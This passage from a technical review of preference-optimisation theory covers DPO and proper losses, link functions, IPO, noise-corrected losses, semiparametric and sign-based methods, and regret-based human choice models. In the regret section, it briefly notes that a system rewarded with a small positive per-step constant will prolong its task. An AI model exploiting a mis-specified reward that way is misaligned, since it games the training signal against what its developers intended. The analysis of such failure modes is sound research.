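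The first two rows lead from AB to BC, and the last two lead from A to B. Because the steps are equal, monotonicity requires people to choose AB over BC exactly as often as A over B. In the BTL model, they choose AB over BC with probability 0.711 and A over B with probability 0.731. The conflict remains for every α between 0 and 1, so the BTL model with three evenly spaced answers does not satisfy the axioms. To satisfy them, people would have to choose A over C with probability 0.962 instead of the BTL model's 0.881. A straight-line link, in which the probability rises by 0.231 for each unit of utility, gives 0.962.

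Zhou and colleagues could weaken the axioms. If they required bearability only of single answers, the argument against abstention would fail, and their proof seems to need only this weaker axiom. If they applied monotonicity only to single answers, the theory would again allow the BTL model, which already has the form F(u(A) − u(B)), but the general theorem would again need solvability. Neither change would affect their results about losses, which assume only that the link is increasing.

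### Penalties other than Kullback-Leibler

DPO's log-ratios come from the penalty in the RLHF objective, and Zhou and colleagues ask which other penalties could replace it. They consider repeated training, where the trained policy from one stage becomes the reference policy for the next, and they want it to be the best starting point whatever the new rewards are. They therefore require the penalty on any policy to be lowest when the reference is that same policy. This is properness again, with the policy as the true probability and the reference as the forecast. The penalty is therefore a Bregman divergence, apart from a term that does not depend on the reference.

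For a smooth convex function φ, the Bregman divergence of p from q is

D(p ‖ q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − (p − q) · φ′(q)

This is the height of φ at p above its tangent at q. It is never negative, and it is zero when p equals q. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, explain that for a proper loss with two outcomes, the extra expected loss from forecasting q when the truth is p is a Bregman divergence, with φ equal to minus the lowest achievable expected loss. If people choose A with probability 0.8, forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.8 raises the expected log loss from 0.500 to 0.592, and the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two probabilities. Under the squared loss, the same error raises the expected loss by 0.04, the square of 0.2.

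With such a penalty, and with β = 1, every answer that the best policy can give satisfies

r(x, y) = λ(x) + G_y(π) − G_y(π_ref)

where G_y is minus the proper loss charged when the outcome is y. The term λ(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison just as β ln Z(x) does in DPO. For the log loss, G_y is ln π(y|x), and the formula gives back DPO's log-ratio.

For other proper losses, G_y may depend on the probabilities of all the other answers, and a language model has too many possible answers to compute them all. Zhou and colleagues prove that with more than two possible answers, the log loss is the only proper loss whose value for each answer depends on that answer's probability alone. The proof is short when the losses are smooth. A developer minimises the sum of p_i ℓ_i(q_i) over forecasts q that add up to one. At the minimum, p_i ℓ_i′(q_i) must be the same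 for every answer, or shifting probability from one answer to another would lower the sum. Properness puts the minimum at q = p, so p_i ℓ_i′(p_i) must be the same for every answer. With three answers, p_1 and p_2 can vary while p_3 stays fixed, and the common value stays fixed too because it equals p_3 ℓ_3′(p_3). So ℓ_i′(p) is a constant divided by p, and ℓ_i is a multiple of −ln p plus a constant. With only two answers, p_2 is always 1 − p_1, so this argument fails and many other losses qualify. Versions of this result go back almost seventy years, and Zhou and colleagues remove several technical assumptions.

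The squared loss is an example of this problem. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the loss is (1 − q_i)² when answer i occurs, where q_i is the forecast probability of that answer. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is then 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so a forecaster does best by giving zero probability to an answer that occurs 10% of the time.

There is a simple way around the restriction. A developer can treat each answer as a separate yes-or-no question, charge a proper two-outcome loss on every question, and add the charges. The sum is proper, and in a comparison of two answers almost all the terms cancel. With the log loss on each question, what remains is

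ln(π(A)/(1 − π(A))) − ln(π(B)/(1 − π(B)))

less the same expression for the reference policy. The log-odds have replaced the log-probabilities. Zhou and colleagues identify this as the design of ORPO, a variant of DPO that trains without a reference policy, so the reference terms drop out. If π(A) is the probability of a whole answer, it is usually so small that 1 − π(A) is practically one, and the change makes little difference. Not every variant stays within the theory. AlphaPO replaces the logarithm with a power of the probability, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this can break properness.

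### Pairing any loss with any link

In the general method, the loss on a record is ψ(−Δ), where Δ is the reward that the policy implies for the chosen answer minus the reward it implies for the rejected one, and ψ is a strictly increasing function that the developer picks. DPO uses ψ(z) = ln(1 + e^z). Zhou and colleagues prove that for any strictly increasing ψ and any strictly increasing link, some strictly proper loss connects the two.

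The proof builds the loss from one of its halves. Let q be the forecast that A wins. A loss for two outcomes consists of a charge ℓ_A(q) when A wins and a charge ℓ_B(q) when B wins. As Reid and Williamson explain, in a smooth proper loss each half determines the other up to a constant, because the slopes must satisfy

ℓ_A′(q) = −((1 − q)/q) · ℓ_B′(q)

If the true probability is p, the slope of the expected loss is then ℓ_B′(q)(q − p)/q. If ℓ_B is increasing, the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the minimum is at q = p. Zhou and colleagues set ℓ_B(q) to the value of ψ at the utility difference that the link assigns to q. This ℓ_B is increasing because ψ and the link are, so a suitable ℓ_A always exists.

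The argument does not require ψ to be convex, that is, to have a slope that never falls. This surprised Zhou and colleagues, since work on proper losses in machine learning has mostly produced convex training losses. ψ is guaranteed to be convex if the developer derives the link from the loss by setting the utility difference equal to ℓ_B(q) − ℓ_A(q). Zhou and colleagues call this a canonical connection. For the log loss, the difference is ln(q/(1 − q)), which gives the logistic link, so DPO is one of many canonical connections.

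DPO Unchained concludes from the theorem that the human choice model "vanishes", and that a developer can choose ψ and the penalty without thinking about how people choose. The theorem is correct, but that conclusion holds only if training minimises the constructed loss. The following test of the conclusion is not in the paper.

Suppose people choose according to the BTL model, with a true probability of 0.8 for A, and a developer trains with ψ(z) = e^z, so that the loss on each record is exp(−Δ). The construction gives ℓ_B(q) = q/(1 − q) and ℓ_A(q) = ln((1 − q)/q), which together are strictly proper. But a preference record always lists the winner first, and training averages the same function ψ(−Δ) over all records. When B wins, the loss is q/(1 − q), which matches ℓ_B. When A wins, the loss should be ℓ_A(q), but it is (1 − q)/q, which is ℓ_B with the answers swapped.

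| Forecast that A wins | Expected cost in training | Expected value of the constructed proper loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | −0.155 |
| 0.800 (true) | 1.000 | −0.309 |
| 0.900 | 1.889 | 0.042 |

The constructed loss is lowest at the true probability, 0.8, but the training objective is lowest at two thirds. In terms of the reward gap d between A and B, the training objective is 0.8e^(−d) + 0.2e^d, which is lowest at d = 0.693, where σ(d) = 0.667. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the trained policy still favours A, but by 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

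### The link inside each loss

The same calculation works for any smooth ψ. If people choose A with probability p, the expected cost is pψ(−d) + (1 − p)ψ(d). At a minimum its slope is zero, so pψ′(−d) = (1 − p)ψ′(d), and therefore

p = ψ′(d)/(ψ′(d) + ψ′(−d))

Each ψ thus has its own link. Training recovers people's utilities if their choices follow that link and distorts them otherwise.

For DPO, ψ′ is the logistic curve and the formula gives σ(d), which agrees with the standard result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that minimising the logistic loss recovers the true log-odds. The same agreement holds for every canonical connection whose two halves are symmetric, meaning ℓ_A(q) = ℓ_B(1 − q). In those cases, the half used in training determines the other.

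For the exponential loss, the formula gives σ(2d). This mismatch is harmless if the developer knows about it, because every gap is half its true size and halving β gives the same optimal policy as DPO. Other losses distort different pairs by different amounts, so no change of β corrects them all. The gap between answers A and C may then differ from the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and the trained policy is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

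With the sigmoid loss, where ψ is the logistic curve itself, there may be no finite gap to recover. The curve has the same slope at d and −d, so the formula gives one half at every d. The loss on each record is one minus the forecast for the winner. This is the linear loss again, the standard example of an improper loss, and training on it pushes the scores apart without limit unless the split is even. The sigmoid loss still satisfies the theorem, which supplies a strictly proper loss that matches it when B wins: the loss is q when B wins and q − ln q when A wins.

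To recover the guarantee, a developer can use both halves. The simplest way is to put the two answers of each record in a random order and apply ℓ_A if the first one won or ℓ_B if the second one did. With the exponential loss and a logistic link, the average loss per record is then (exp(−Δ) − Δ)/2. The extra term moves the minimum for a true probability of 0.8 from 0.693 to 1.386, as the BTL model requires. But the developer has to know the link to work out ℓ_A, so the training loss again depends on the choice model.

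Whether the mismatch matters depends on the purpose of the training. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective earns a higher expected true reward than the reference policy whenever the learned reward ranks answers correctly, regardless of the sizes of the gaps between rewards. A developer who only wants to improve on the reference policy can therefore accept a loss that preserves the ranking. But this is a weak requirement, since a reward model with hugely inflated gaps also meets it while giving a policy that almost never produces the second-best answer.

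Non-convex losses also have an advantage when records contain mistakes. Reid and Williamson show that no convex proper loss is robust to mislabelled records. Nishimori and colleagues instead use losses, such as the sigmoid loss, whose values at Δ and −Δ add up to a constant K. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the expected loss becomes (1 − 2ε) times the clean loss plus εK. When ε is below one half, the reward function with the lower loss on clean labels therefore also has the lower loss on noisy ones. In exchange for this robustness, the sigmoid loss gives up the information in the choice frequencies, since an 80 to 20 split and a 60 to 40 split push the scores in the same direction without limit. It therefore suits a developer who regards every minority choice as an error rather than a real preference.

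### Margins and length

Zhou and colleagues also use their theory to justify two adjustments that developers had added to DPO without a derivation. One requires the chosen answer to win by a margin, and the other corrects for the length of answers. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses both.

With a margin γ, the loss on a record is −ln σ(Δ − γ). The derivation adds a constant to one half of a proper loss. The loss stays proper because its expected value changes by an amount that does not depend on the forecast, but the link becomes F(z) = σ(z − γ). For a positive γ, F(z) + F(−z) is less than one, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the margin complies with KLST*.

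The inequality holds, but bearability fails. If γ = 1, people choose each of two identical answers with probability σ(−1), or 0.269, and abstain 46 per cent of the time. Bearability requires F(0) to be one half, so only a margin of zero satisfies it. The margin may describe people better than bearability does. With a margin, abstention is most common between equally good answers and becomes less common as their utilities move apart, falling to 22 per cent at a difference of 2. Labelers plausibly do decline to choose between two answers that seem equally good.

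Even for people who abstain in this way, the margin loss does not recover their utilities. A dataset of chosen and rejected answers does not record abstentions. Suppose γ = 1 and 80 per cent of those who do choose pick A. The link then implies a utility difference of 0.97, but minimising the margin loss on the same records gives a difference of 2.15, more than twice as large. A developer could reasonably want the larger difference for an engineering reason, as a safety factor.

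The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so long answers have tiny probabilities. To correct for length, Zhou and colleagues look for the single probability closest to those of all the pieces, as measured by a Bregman divergence. If the divergence is Kullback-Leibler, the solution is the geometric mean, whose logarithm is ln π(y|x) divided by the number of pieces. This is SimPO's correction. If every piece has probability 0.5, answers of ten and twenty pieces both get a value of 0.5, although their raw probabilities differ by a factor of about a thousand.

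Choosing the Itakura-Saito divergence instead gives the harmonic mean, whose logarithm equals ln π(y|x) plus a coefficient times the number of pieces, as in some other variants. Zhou and colleagues suggest subtracting one from the number of pieces, so that a single-piece answer needs no correction. These derivations show that the corrections fit into the method, but they do not give a developer a reason to prefer one correction to another, because the correction follows from the choice of divergence and not from any fact about labelers.

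### The case for separating loss from choice

Zhou and colleagues have a practical reason for avoiding specific choice models. They observe that most variants of DPO still rely on the BTL model, which they call a "straitjacket", and that others abandon any connection to human choice. In their view, a theory that supports many losses lets researchers explore them without relying on BTL or giving up that connection. They also suggest that it may reduce the bias that comes from building one specific model of choice into an algorithm. Researchers can then focus on the axioms instead of the exact shape of the link. Zhou and colleagues think the axioms deserve study in sensitive applications where fairness is at stake, though they grant that a normative theory "can only deliver on its premises".

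A developer can depart from the logistic loss, and even use a nonconvex loss, without leaving the theory of proper losses. The worry about bias is harder to dismiss. Every smooth ψ brings its own link into training, so a developer who ignores the choice model has still picked a choice model, and is less likely to notice if it fits badly.

They illustrate the new freedom with an experiment on a non-convex loss. For gaps Δ above ln(2/a), the loss equals exp(−Δ). Below that point it levels off at a, so a record the policy gets badly wrong adds only a limited amount to the loss. The larger a is, the closer the loss comes to the exponential. They used this loss to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for 200 steps of eight records each on a public preference dataset. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then judged the trained model's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark against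 those of a model trained with the exponential loss.

| Value of a | Win rate against the exponential loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44.6% |
| 6 | 54.5% |
| 3 | 53.0% |

These figures average two runs, with no estimate of their uncertainty. With a = 10 the loss differs from the exponential only when the gap is below −1.61, so its win rate should be the closest to 50 per cent, but it is the furthest away. That suggests differences of about five points may be mostly chance. The comparison also omits DPO's own logistic loss. Zhou and colleagues call it a toy experiment and say they don't mean it to support firm conclusions.

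The link formula gives a reason for caution about longer training with this loss. For moderate gaps the formula behaves like the exponential, but if people choose A over B by more than a²/4 to 1, the expected loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. With a = 10 the limit is 25 to 1. With a = 3 it is 2.25 to 1, so the gap would grow indefinitely for any pair on which more than about 69 per cent of people agree, including the two replies to the professor. Two hundred steps are too few to show whether that harms a model.

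## When people do not choose as the loss assumes

DPO's logistic loss can also increase a reward gap without limit. Suppose all hundred people prefer the polite reply to a copy of it with a spelling mistake. Under the BTL model, a choice probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in utility, although nobody cares much about the mistake. The logistic link is wrong for this pair, and a developer can try to replace it, estimate it or do without it. But changing the link cannot correct the loss if people are comparing something other than the quantity it assumes.

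### Unanimous choices and IPO

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises an objection about unanimous choices that Azar and colleagues raised in 2023. When preferences are deterministic or nearly so, DPO overfits the data at the expense of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The DPO loss on a record, −ln σ(Δ), keeps falling as the implied reward gap Δ grows. Whether β is 0.1 or 10, the lowest loss requires the probability of the rejected answer to fall to zero. The problem is common because datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, and a single judgement is always unanimous.

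Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective. The policy should maximise the average of Ψ(P(y over y′)) minus the usual penalty weighted by β. Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a distribution μ of competing answers, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. If Ψ(P) is ln(P/(1 − P)) and the BTL model is true, this is the RLHF objective with utility as the reward, apart from a constant. But this Ψ is infinite when P is 1. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(P) = P instead.

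The reward of an answer is then its win rate g(y), the probability that people choose it over a competitor drawn from μ. The closed form for the best policy still applies, so for any two answers

β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β ln(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) = g(y) − g(y′)

The right-hand side cannot exceed 1, so the gap is always finite. A developer could train the policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, a form of the loss that appears in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025). The win rates are unknown, but if both answers in every record come from μ, single judgements can stand in for them. The target becomes 1 if y won and 0 if y′ won. Averaging over competitors turns these judgements into win rates, and the squared error changes only by a constant. Using each record in both orders gives (Δ − 1)² + Δ², which equals 2(Δ − ½)² + ½. The IPO loss is therefore

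L = E[(Δ − ½)²]

If everyone chooses A over B and the dataset contains no other pair, the best Δ is ½. With β = 0.1, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and then stop rising. With β = 1, they rise by a factor of only 1.65, so the penalty again limits how much the odds change.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free" and reports that Azar and colleagues showed DPO overfits, and IPO does not, in a synthetic problem with a fixed set of options. The label is too strong, because for a single pair IPO's squared loss assumes a straight-line link. If 80 per cent of people choose A, the expected loss on the pair is 0.8(Δ − ½)² + 0.2(Δ + ½)², which is lowest at Δ = 0.3. In general, if a share P choose A, the minimum is at Δ = P − ½. If people follow the BTL model, IPO therefore compresses large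 utility differences, and doubling the difference from 1.39 to 2.77 raises the fitted gap only from 0.30 to 0.44.

IPO avoids assuming that choices come from utilities, but it assumes that the win rate is the right thing to maximise, and the win rate depends on the competitors. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two to one. If 80 per cent of the competitors are copies of B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, A has the highest win rate, at 62 per cent, and C the lowest, at 38 per cent. If 80 per cent are copies of C instead, with the rest split evenly between A and B, B has the highest win rate.

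Win rates also handle the spelling mistake well when there are many competing replies, because the two versions of the reply win almost equally often against the others. But if each reply appears in only one record, a flexible policy can set every gap to ½, and so treat a spelling mistake and a dangerous error alike.

Because Δ measures movement from the reference policy, IPO can also fit a record perfectly and still leave the answers in the wrong order. By the condition in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), this happens at β = 0.1 when the reference policy is more than 148 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but, like DPO, does not keep each probability close to its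 reference value.

### Correcting for mistaken labels

A labeler who clicks the wrong button causes a different departure from the logistic link. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, suppose that noise reverses a fraction η of the labels. The choice probability becomes (1 − η)σ(d) + ησ(−d), where d is the utility difference, so it never exceeds 1 − η. If η is 0.1, a true 80 per cent preference appears in the data as 74 per cent, and an ordinary reward model fits a gap of 1.05 instead of 1.39. The corrected loss, for reward models and DPO alike, is

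−ln((e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)), with a = η/(1 − η)

Apart from a constant, this is the log loss with the flattened link. Since nobody observes η, Wang and colleagues treat a as a tunable setting, and they prove that the loss still has the right optimum if the developer overestimates η. The proof relies on their assumption that without noise people would always choose the better answer. If people really split 80 to 20 and the developer sets η to 0.2, the correction treats the whole minority as mistaken, and the forecast reaches 0.8 only at an infinite gap.

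### Leaving the link unrestricted

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) estimates the link, the function that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability, from the data along with the policy. It keeps the assumption from random utility theory that people are more likely to choose an answer the more its reward exceeds the other's, but leaves the shape of the link open. Econometricians have studied such models since the 1970s, but usually to estimate a small number of parameters rather than to train a policy.

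The derivation follows DPO's up to the point where β times the difference in log-ratios would enter the logistic curve. Since the link is unknown, β can be absorbed into it. Choices then depend on the prompt and the answers through a single number, the difference t between the log-ratios:

P(A over B) = Ψ(t), where Ψ is an unknown increasing function

Econometricians call this a single-index model. As with utility in the BTL model, the data do not determine the scale of t. Kallus therefore has the developer set a limit on divergence from the reference policy, and this limit determines how much to scale the log-ratios.

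It is harder to show that the data determine more than the order of the gaps. The argument relies on gaps adding up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C 80 per cent of the time each. The gap between A and C is then twice as large as either of the other two. Under the logistic curve, people would choose A over C 94.1 per cent of the time, and under the normal curve, 95.4 per cent. With enough varied comparisons, this reasoning determines the whole link. Kallus proves that this works when there are at least three possible answers and the data contain sufficiently rich combinations of gaps.

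He offers three training methods:

- Profiled SPO finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that it approaches the best policy as data accumulate, but not how fast.
- Orthogonalized SPO estimates how often people choose an answer at each value of the index and uses that curve in the log loss. Small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. For simple classes of policies, the policy error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records.
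- Ranking SPO compares pairs with other pairs. It looks for a policy whose index is higher on comparisons that the first answer won than on comparisons that it lost, so it needs no estimate of the link.

The guarantees weaken for flexible policies. In one case that Kallus works out, the error of the orthogonalized method shrinks as n^(−1/4) and that of the ranking method as n^(−1/12), where n is the number of records. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with the orthogonalized method and 4,096 times as much with the ranking method. All these results assume that the policies considered include the best one and that training finds the exact optimum, which the practical algorithms only approximate. For ranking, Kallus uses a variant of DPO that adds the gaps from two records before applying the logistic loss, and his theorem does not cover that variant.

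His main experiment simulated choices among ten options, with 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs. He started from a logistic link and gradually flattened its middle. Under the original link, people would choose the better option 98 per cent of the time for a gap of 1. At the most extreme setting, they would choose it 56 per cent of the time for a gap of 1 and 94 per cent for a gap of 2. All the methods did well with the logistic link. As the link flattened, DPO's reward fell, as did the ranking method's, which still used a logistic loss. The orthogonalized method did best throughout, and the profiled method was less accurate but stayed roughly level.

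Kallus then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 5,000 prompts with two answers each. A separate reward model supplied the true rewards, from which he generated choices using the same family of links. DPO again performed worse as the link departed from the logistic curve. Of the new methods, the ranking variant was the most stable, and the other two were noisy. With four runs per method, Kallus asks readers to treat the results as qualitative. He says the experiment tests the effect of a wrong link, not alignment with human judgement.

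### Using only the sign

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the link. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and generates behaviour from both the old and the changed policy. A judge says which behaviour is better. If the changed policy wins a majority of comparisons, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and if it loses, the opposite way. A 51 per cent majority has the same effect as a 99 per cent majority.

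The link function must still be increasing, smooth and symmetric, with a choice probability of one half and a positive slope where the rewards are equal. Zhang and Ying prove that, under these conditions and some conditions on the policy, the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would improve, given enough steps, comparisons and examples per comparison. That policy may not be the best one overall.

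Judges need to see several examples from each policy per comparison, because a majority vote based on single examples can favour the policy with the lower average reward. Suppose the old policy always earns 10, and the changed policy earns 7 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, an average of 12.2. A judge who follows the BTL model and sees one example from each will choose the changed policy only 43 per cent of the time. If judges see large batches and compare their averages, they will prefer the changed policy. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not average large batches accurately.

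The experiments tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 50 runs per setting. A program acted as the judge, choosing with either a logistic or a linear link, and each step used a single comparison. The table shows the average final reward. ZPG also makes random changes, but it converts choices into reward differences with a logistic link. The evolution strategy keeps whichever variant the judge prefers.

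| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, straight-line | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, straight-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

When the link changed, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot, while ZPG lost 388 on one and 248 on the other. Zhang and Ying attribute the difference to the mismatched link. That probably explains part of it, but the evolution strategy assumes no link and still lost 415 points on Hopper. Changing the link also changes how much a single choice reveals about the rewards, which can affect any method.

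A developer who drops the link still relies on a theory of choice. Kallus assumes, as do Zhang and Ying, that a single reward lies behind the choices and that one link applies to every comparison. Answers that are unusually hard to judge, such as the long proof, violate the second assumption. Kallus also considers a weaker assumption, under which the noise can vary from pair to pair as long as its median is zero. He concludes that a developer with a flexible class of policies could then learn little more than which answer in each pair is better. Neither theory covers cyclical choices, and a group of people who disagree may have no common reward.

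Because the experiments use simulated choices, they can measure the harm from a wrong link but cannot show how far human choices depart from the logistic curve.

### Regret instead of summed reward

Even a perfectly estimated link is no help if it takes the wrong quantity as its input. This problem arises when people judge stretches of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement, instead of finished results. The usual model holds that people compare the sums of the rewards within each stretch, called partial returns:

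P(1 over 2) = σ(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2)

The rival model, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, replaces these sums with regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) the expected total from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a stretch is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, and

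P(1 over 2) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

When each action has only one possible outcome, the regret of a stretch of behavior equals V*(start) minus the sum of rewards minus V*(end). Regret therefore depends on where the stretch ends as well as on its rewards.

A delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. It starts three moves away, so the best total is 47. In stretch 1, it makes two moves towards the destination. In stretch 2, it makes two moves in the wrong direction, picks up a coin on each, and ends five moves away with no coins left to collect.

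| | Sum of rewards | Best total from the end state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch 1 | −2 | 49 | 0 |
| Stretch 2 | 0 | 45 | 2 |

Under the partial-return model, people choose stretch 2 with probability σ(2), or 88 per cent. Under the regret model, they choose stretch 1 with the same probability.

The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The regret model predicts that people will still rate the purchase poorly, while the partial-return model predicts that they will rate it well because the ticket won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

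They prove that unlimited choices based on regret are always enough to find the optimal policies, whereas unlimited choices based on partial return sometimes are not. In one counterexample, a safe action earns 0 and a risky action either loses 10 or wins a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is better if the prize is 11, and the safe action is better if it is 9. But people who always choose the higher sum of rewards prefer winning to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to losing, in both cases, so their choices cannot show which action is better. Another counterexample adds the same constant to the reward for every step. This doesn't change any choice between stretches of equal length, but it can turn a reward of −1 per step into +1, and the van would then earn the most by never arriving.

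Knox and colleagues call this analysis normative. They mean that it identifies the choice model that developers would want labelers to follow, if they could choose one, because of what they could learn from the resulting data. This is a third sense of the word, which is also used for axioms and for how a person ought to choose.

### The human study

To find out how people do choose, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where the van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of stretches of driving, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers, along with participants who scored badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting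 a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They scored each model by its average log loss on data that they had held back from fitting.

| Model | Log loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric average. The regret model predicts better, though neither model predicts individual choices well. A separate test supports the idea behind regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the stretch that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

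The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, learning under the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than learning under the partial return model. With larger samples, both always produced one, although regret usually kept a small advantage. The researchers had collected some of the data solely to help the partial return model, so the comparison was not biased against it. Without those data, the partial return model produced a policy worse than random movement.

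The study could test the two models because the researchers had set the rewards and taught them to the participants. In ordinary preference training, nobody knows the true reward. The regret model also requires people to recognise good decisions, which is harder for someone watching an unfamiliar task than for someone who has just practised it.

For most language-model data the dispute makes no difference. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the models agree when two stretches have the same start, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions, so nothing follows either answer and V*(start) cancels. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to build a variant of DPO that works through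 an answer piece by piece. The models would disagree again if labelers compared unfinished answers or parts of a long conversation.

If people judge by regret but a developer assumes partial return, the fitted "reward" for each step is the negative of its regret. In the ideal case this does no harm, because optimal decisions score 0 and all others score less, so maximising the total still selects optimal decisions. But when people choose between stretches of equal length, adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the predicted choices, so the data can't determine that constant. If the fitted scores include a small positive constant, a system that can prolong its task will do so.

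### Contrastive Preference Learning

Calculating regret requires V* and Q*, which change whenever the estimated reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* credits Hejna and colleagues (2023) with Contrastive Preference Learning, which avoids this by expressing regret in terms of the policy, much as DPO does with reward.

Suppose the objective is total reward plus a bonus for randomness, the policy's entropy multiplied by a positive number α. In each state, the best policy then chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α). This is the closed form from RLHF with a reference policy that treats all actions alike. With the bonus included, V*(s) is α times the logarithm of the normalising constant. It follows that

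Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = α ln π*(a|s)

The left-hand side is minus the regret of one step. Putting this into the regret model, with the policy under training in place of π*, gives the loss

L = −E[ln σ(α Σ ln π(a|s) − α Σ ln π(a|s))]

where the first sum runs over the steps of the chosen stretch and the second over those of the rejected one. If α = 1 and the policy gives the two chosen actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the two rejected actions 0.5 and 0.4, the products are 0.72 and 0.20. The forecast that people prefer the chosen stretch is 0.72/0.92, or 0.78, and the loss is 0.245.

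In DPO, the normalising constant cancels only because both answers have the same prompt. Here the constant is part of V*, so the two stretches can start in different states. If a Kullback-Leibler penalty replaces the entropy bonus and each stretch is a complete answer, the formula becomes the DPO loss.

The human study supports this loss only indirectly, because the study measured ordinary regret, while the loss uses a regret that includes an entropy bonus. If two actions are equally good and all others are far worse, the best policy under the bonus takes each about half the time. Each of the two then has a regret of about 0.69α, whereas its ordinary regret is zero.

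### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues have since tried to change how labelers choose instead of changing the loss. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* argues that no model will match people's choices exactly, and that even a perfect model might be hard to use in an algorithm. It therefore tests three ways of getting people to follow a chosen model without changing the rewards behind their judgements.

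In one experiment, researchers showed participants the calculated regret or partial return of each stretch. Participants followed the target model closely, but the method requires knowing the reward that the training is supposed to discover, so it serves only as a proof of concept. In another, the researchers taught participants to apply a model themselves, and participants again followed it closely. In the remaining experiment, changing only the wording of the question moved choices towards the target model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, the researchers tested whether trained participants could apply what they had learned to a new task. Participants did not conform to one of the models at all, and the researchers suggest that the procedure may have been too tiring.

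Training of this kind can make a derivation valid. If labelers choose by partial return after a lesson, a loss based on partial return is the right one for their labels, and it can recover the reward where the data allow. But the good fit is then a result of the lesson, so a developer cannot cite it as evidence that people naturally choose that way. Since labelers have been taught the theory, the relevant test is whether they can follow it on the tasks where the developer needs labels.

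The labels may also no longer reflect what the labelers think is better. Someone trained to count only the rewards within a stretch of driving should choose the van that collects coins while driving away from its destination, even if they think it is driving badly. This need not harm the trained policy, because the algorithm uses the label as a measurement of reward, not a judgment of the driving. But the developer can no longer defend the policy by saying that people preferred its behaviour.

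The case for such training assumes that it leaves people's underlying rewards unchanged. In the van experiments, the researchers could check the results against rewards they had set themselves. No such standard exists for the two replies to the professor. If training labelers changes the split from 80–20 to 95–5, they may have become better at reporting their preferences, or they may have adopted the trainer's preferences. We cannot tell which from the new labels alone.

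## Choosing among more than two answers

A choice between two answers doesn't show what the person would have chosen if a third had been available. The BTL model still makes a prediction about this. Under IIA, adding a new answer reduces each existing answer's share of choices by the same proportion, so the odds between them don't change.

### The red bus and the blue bus

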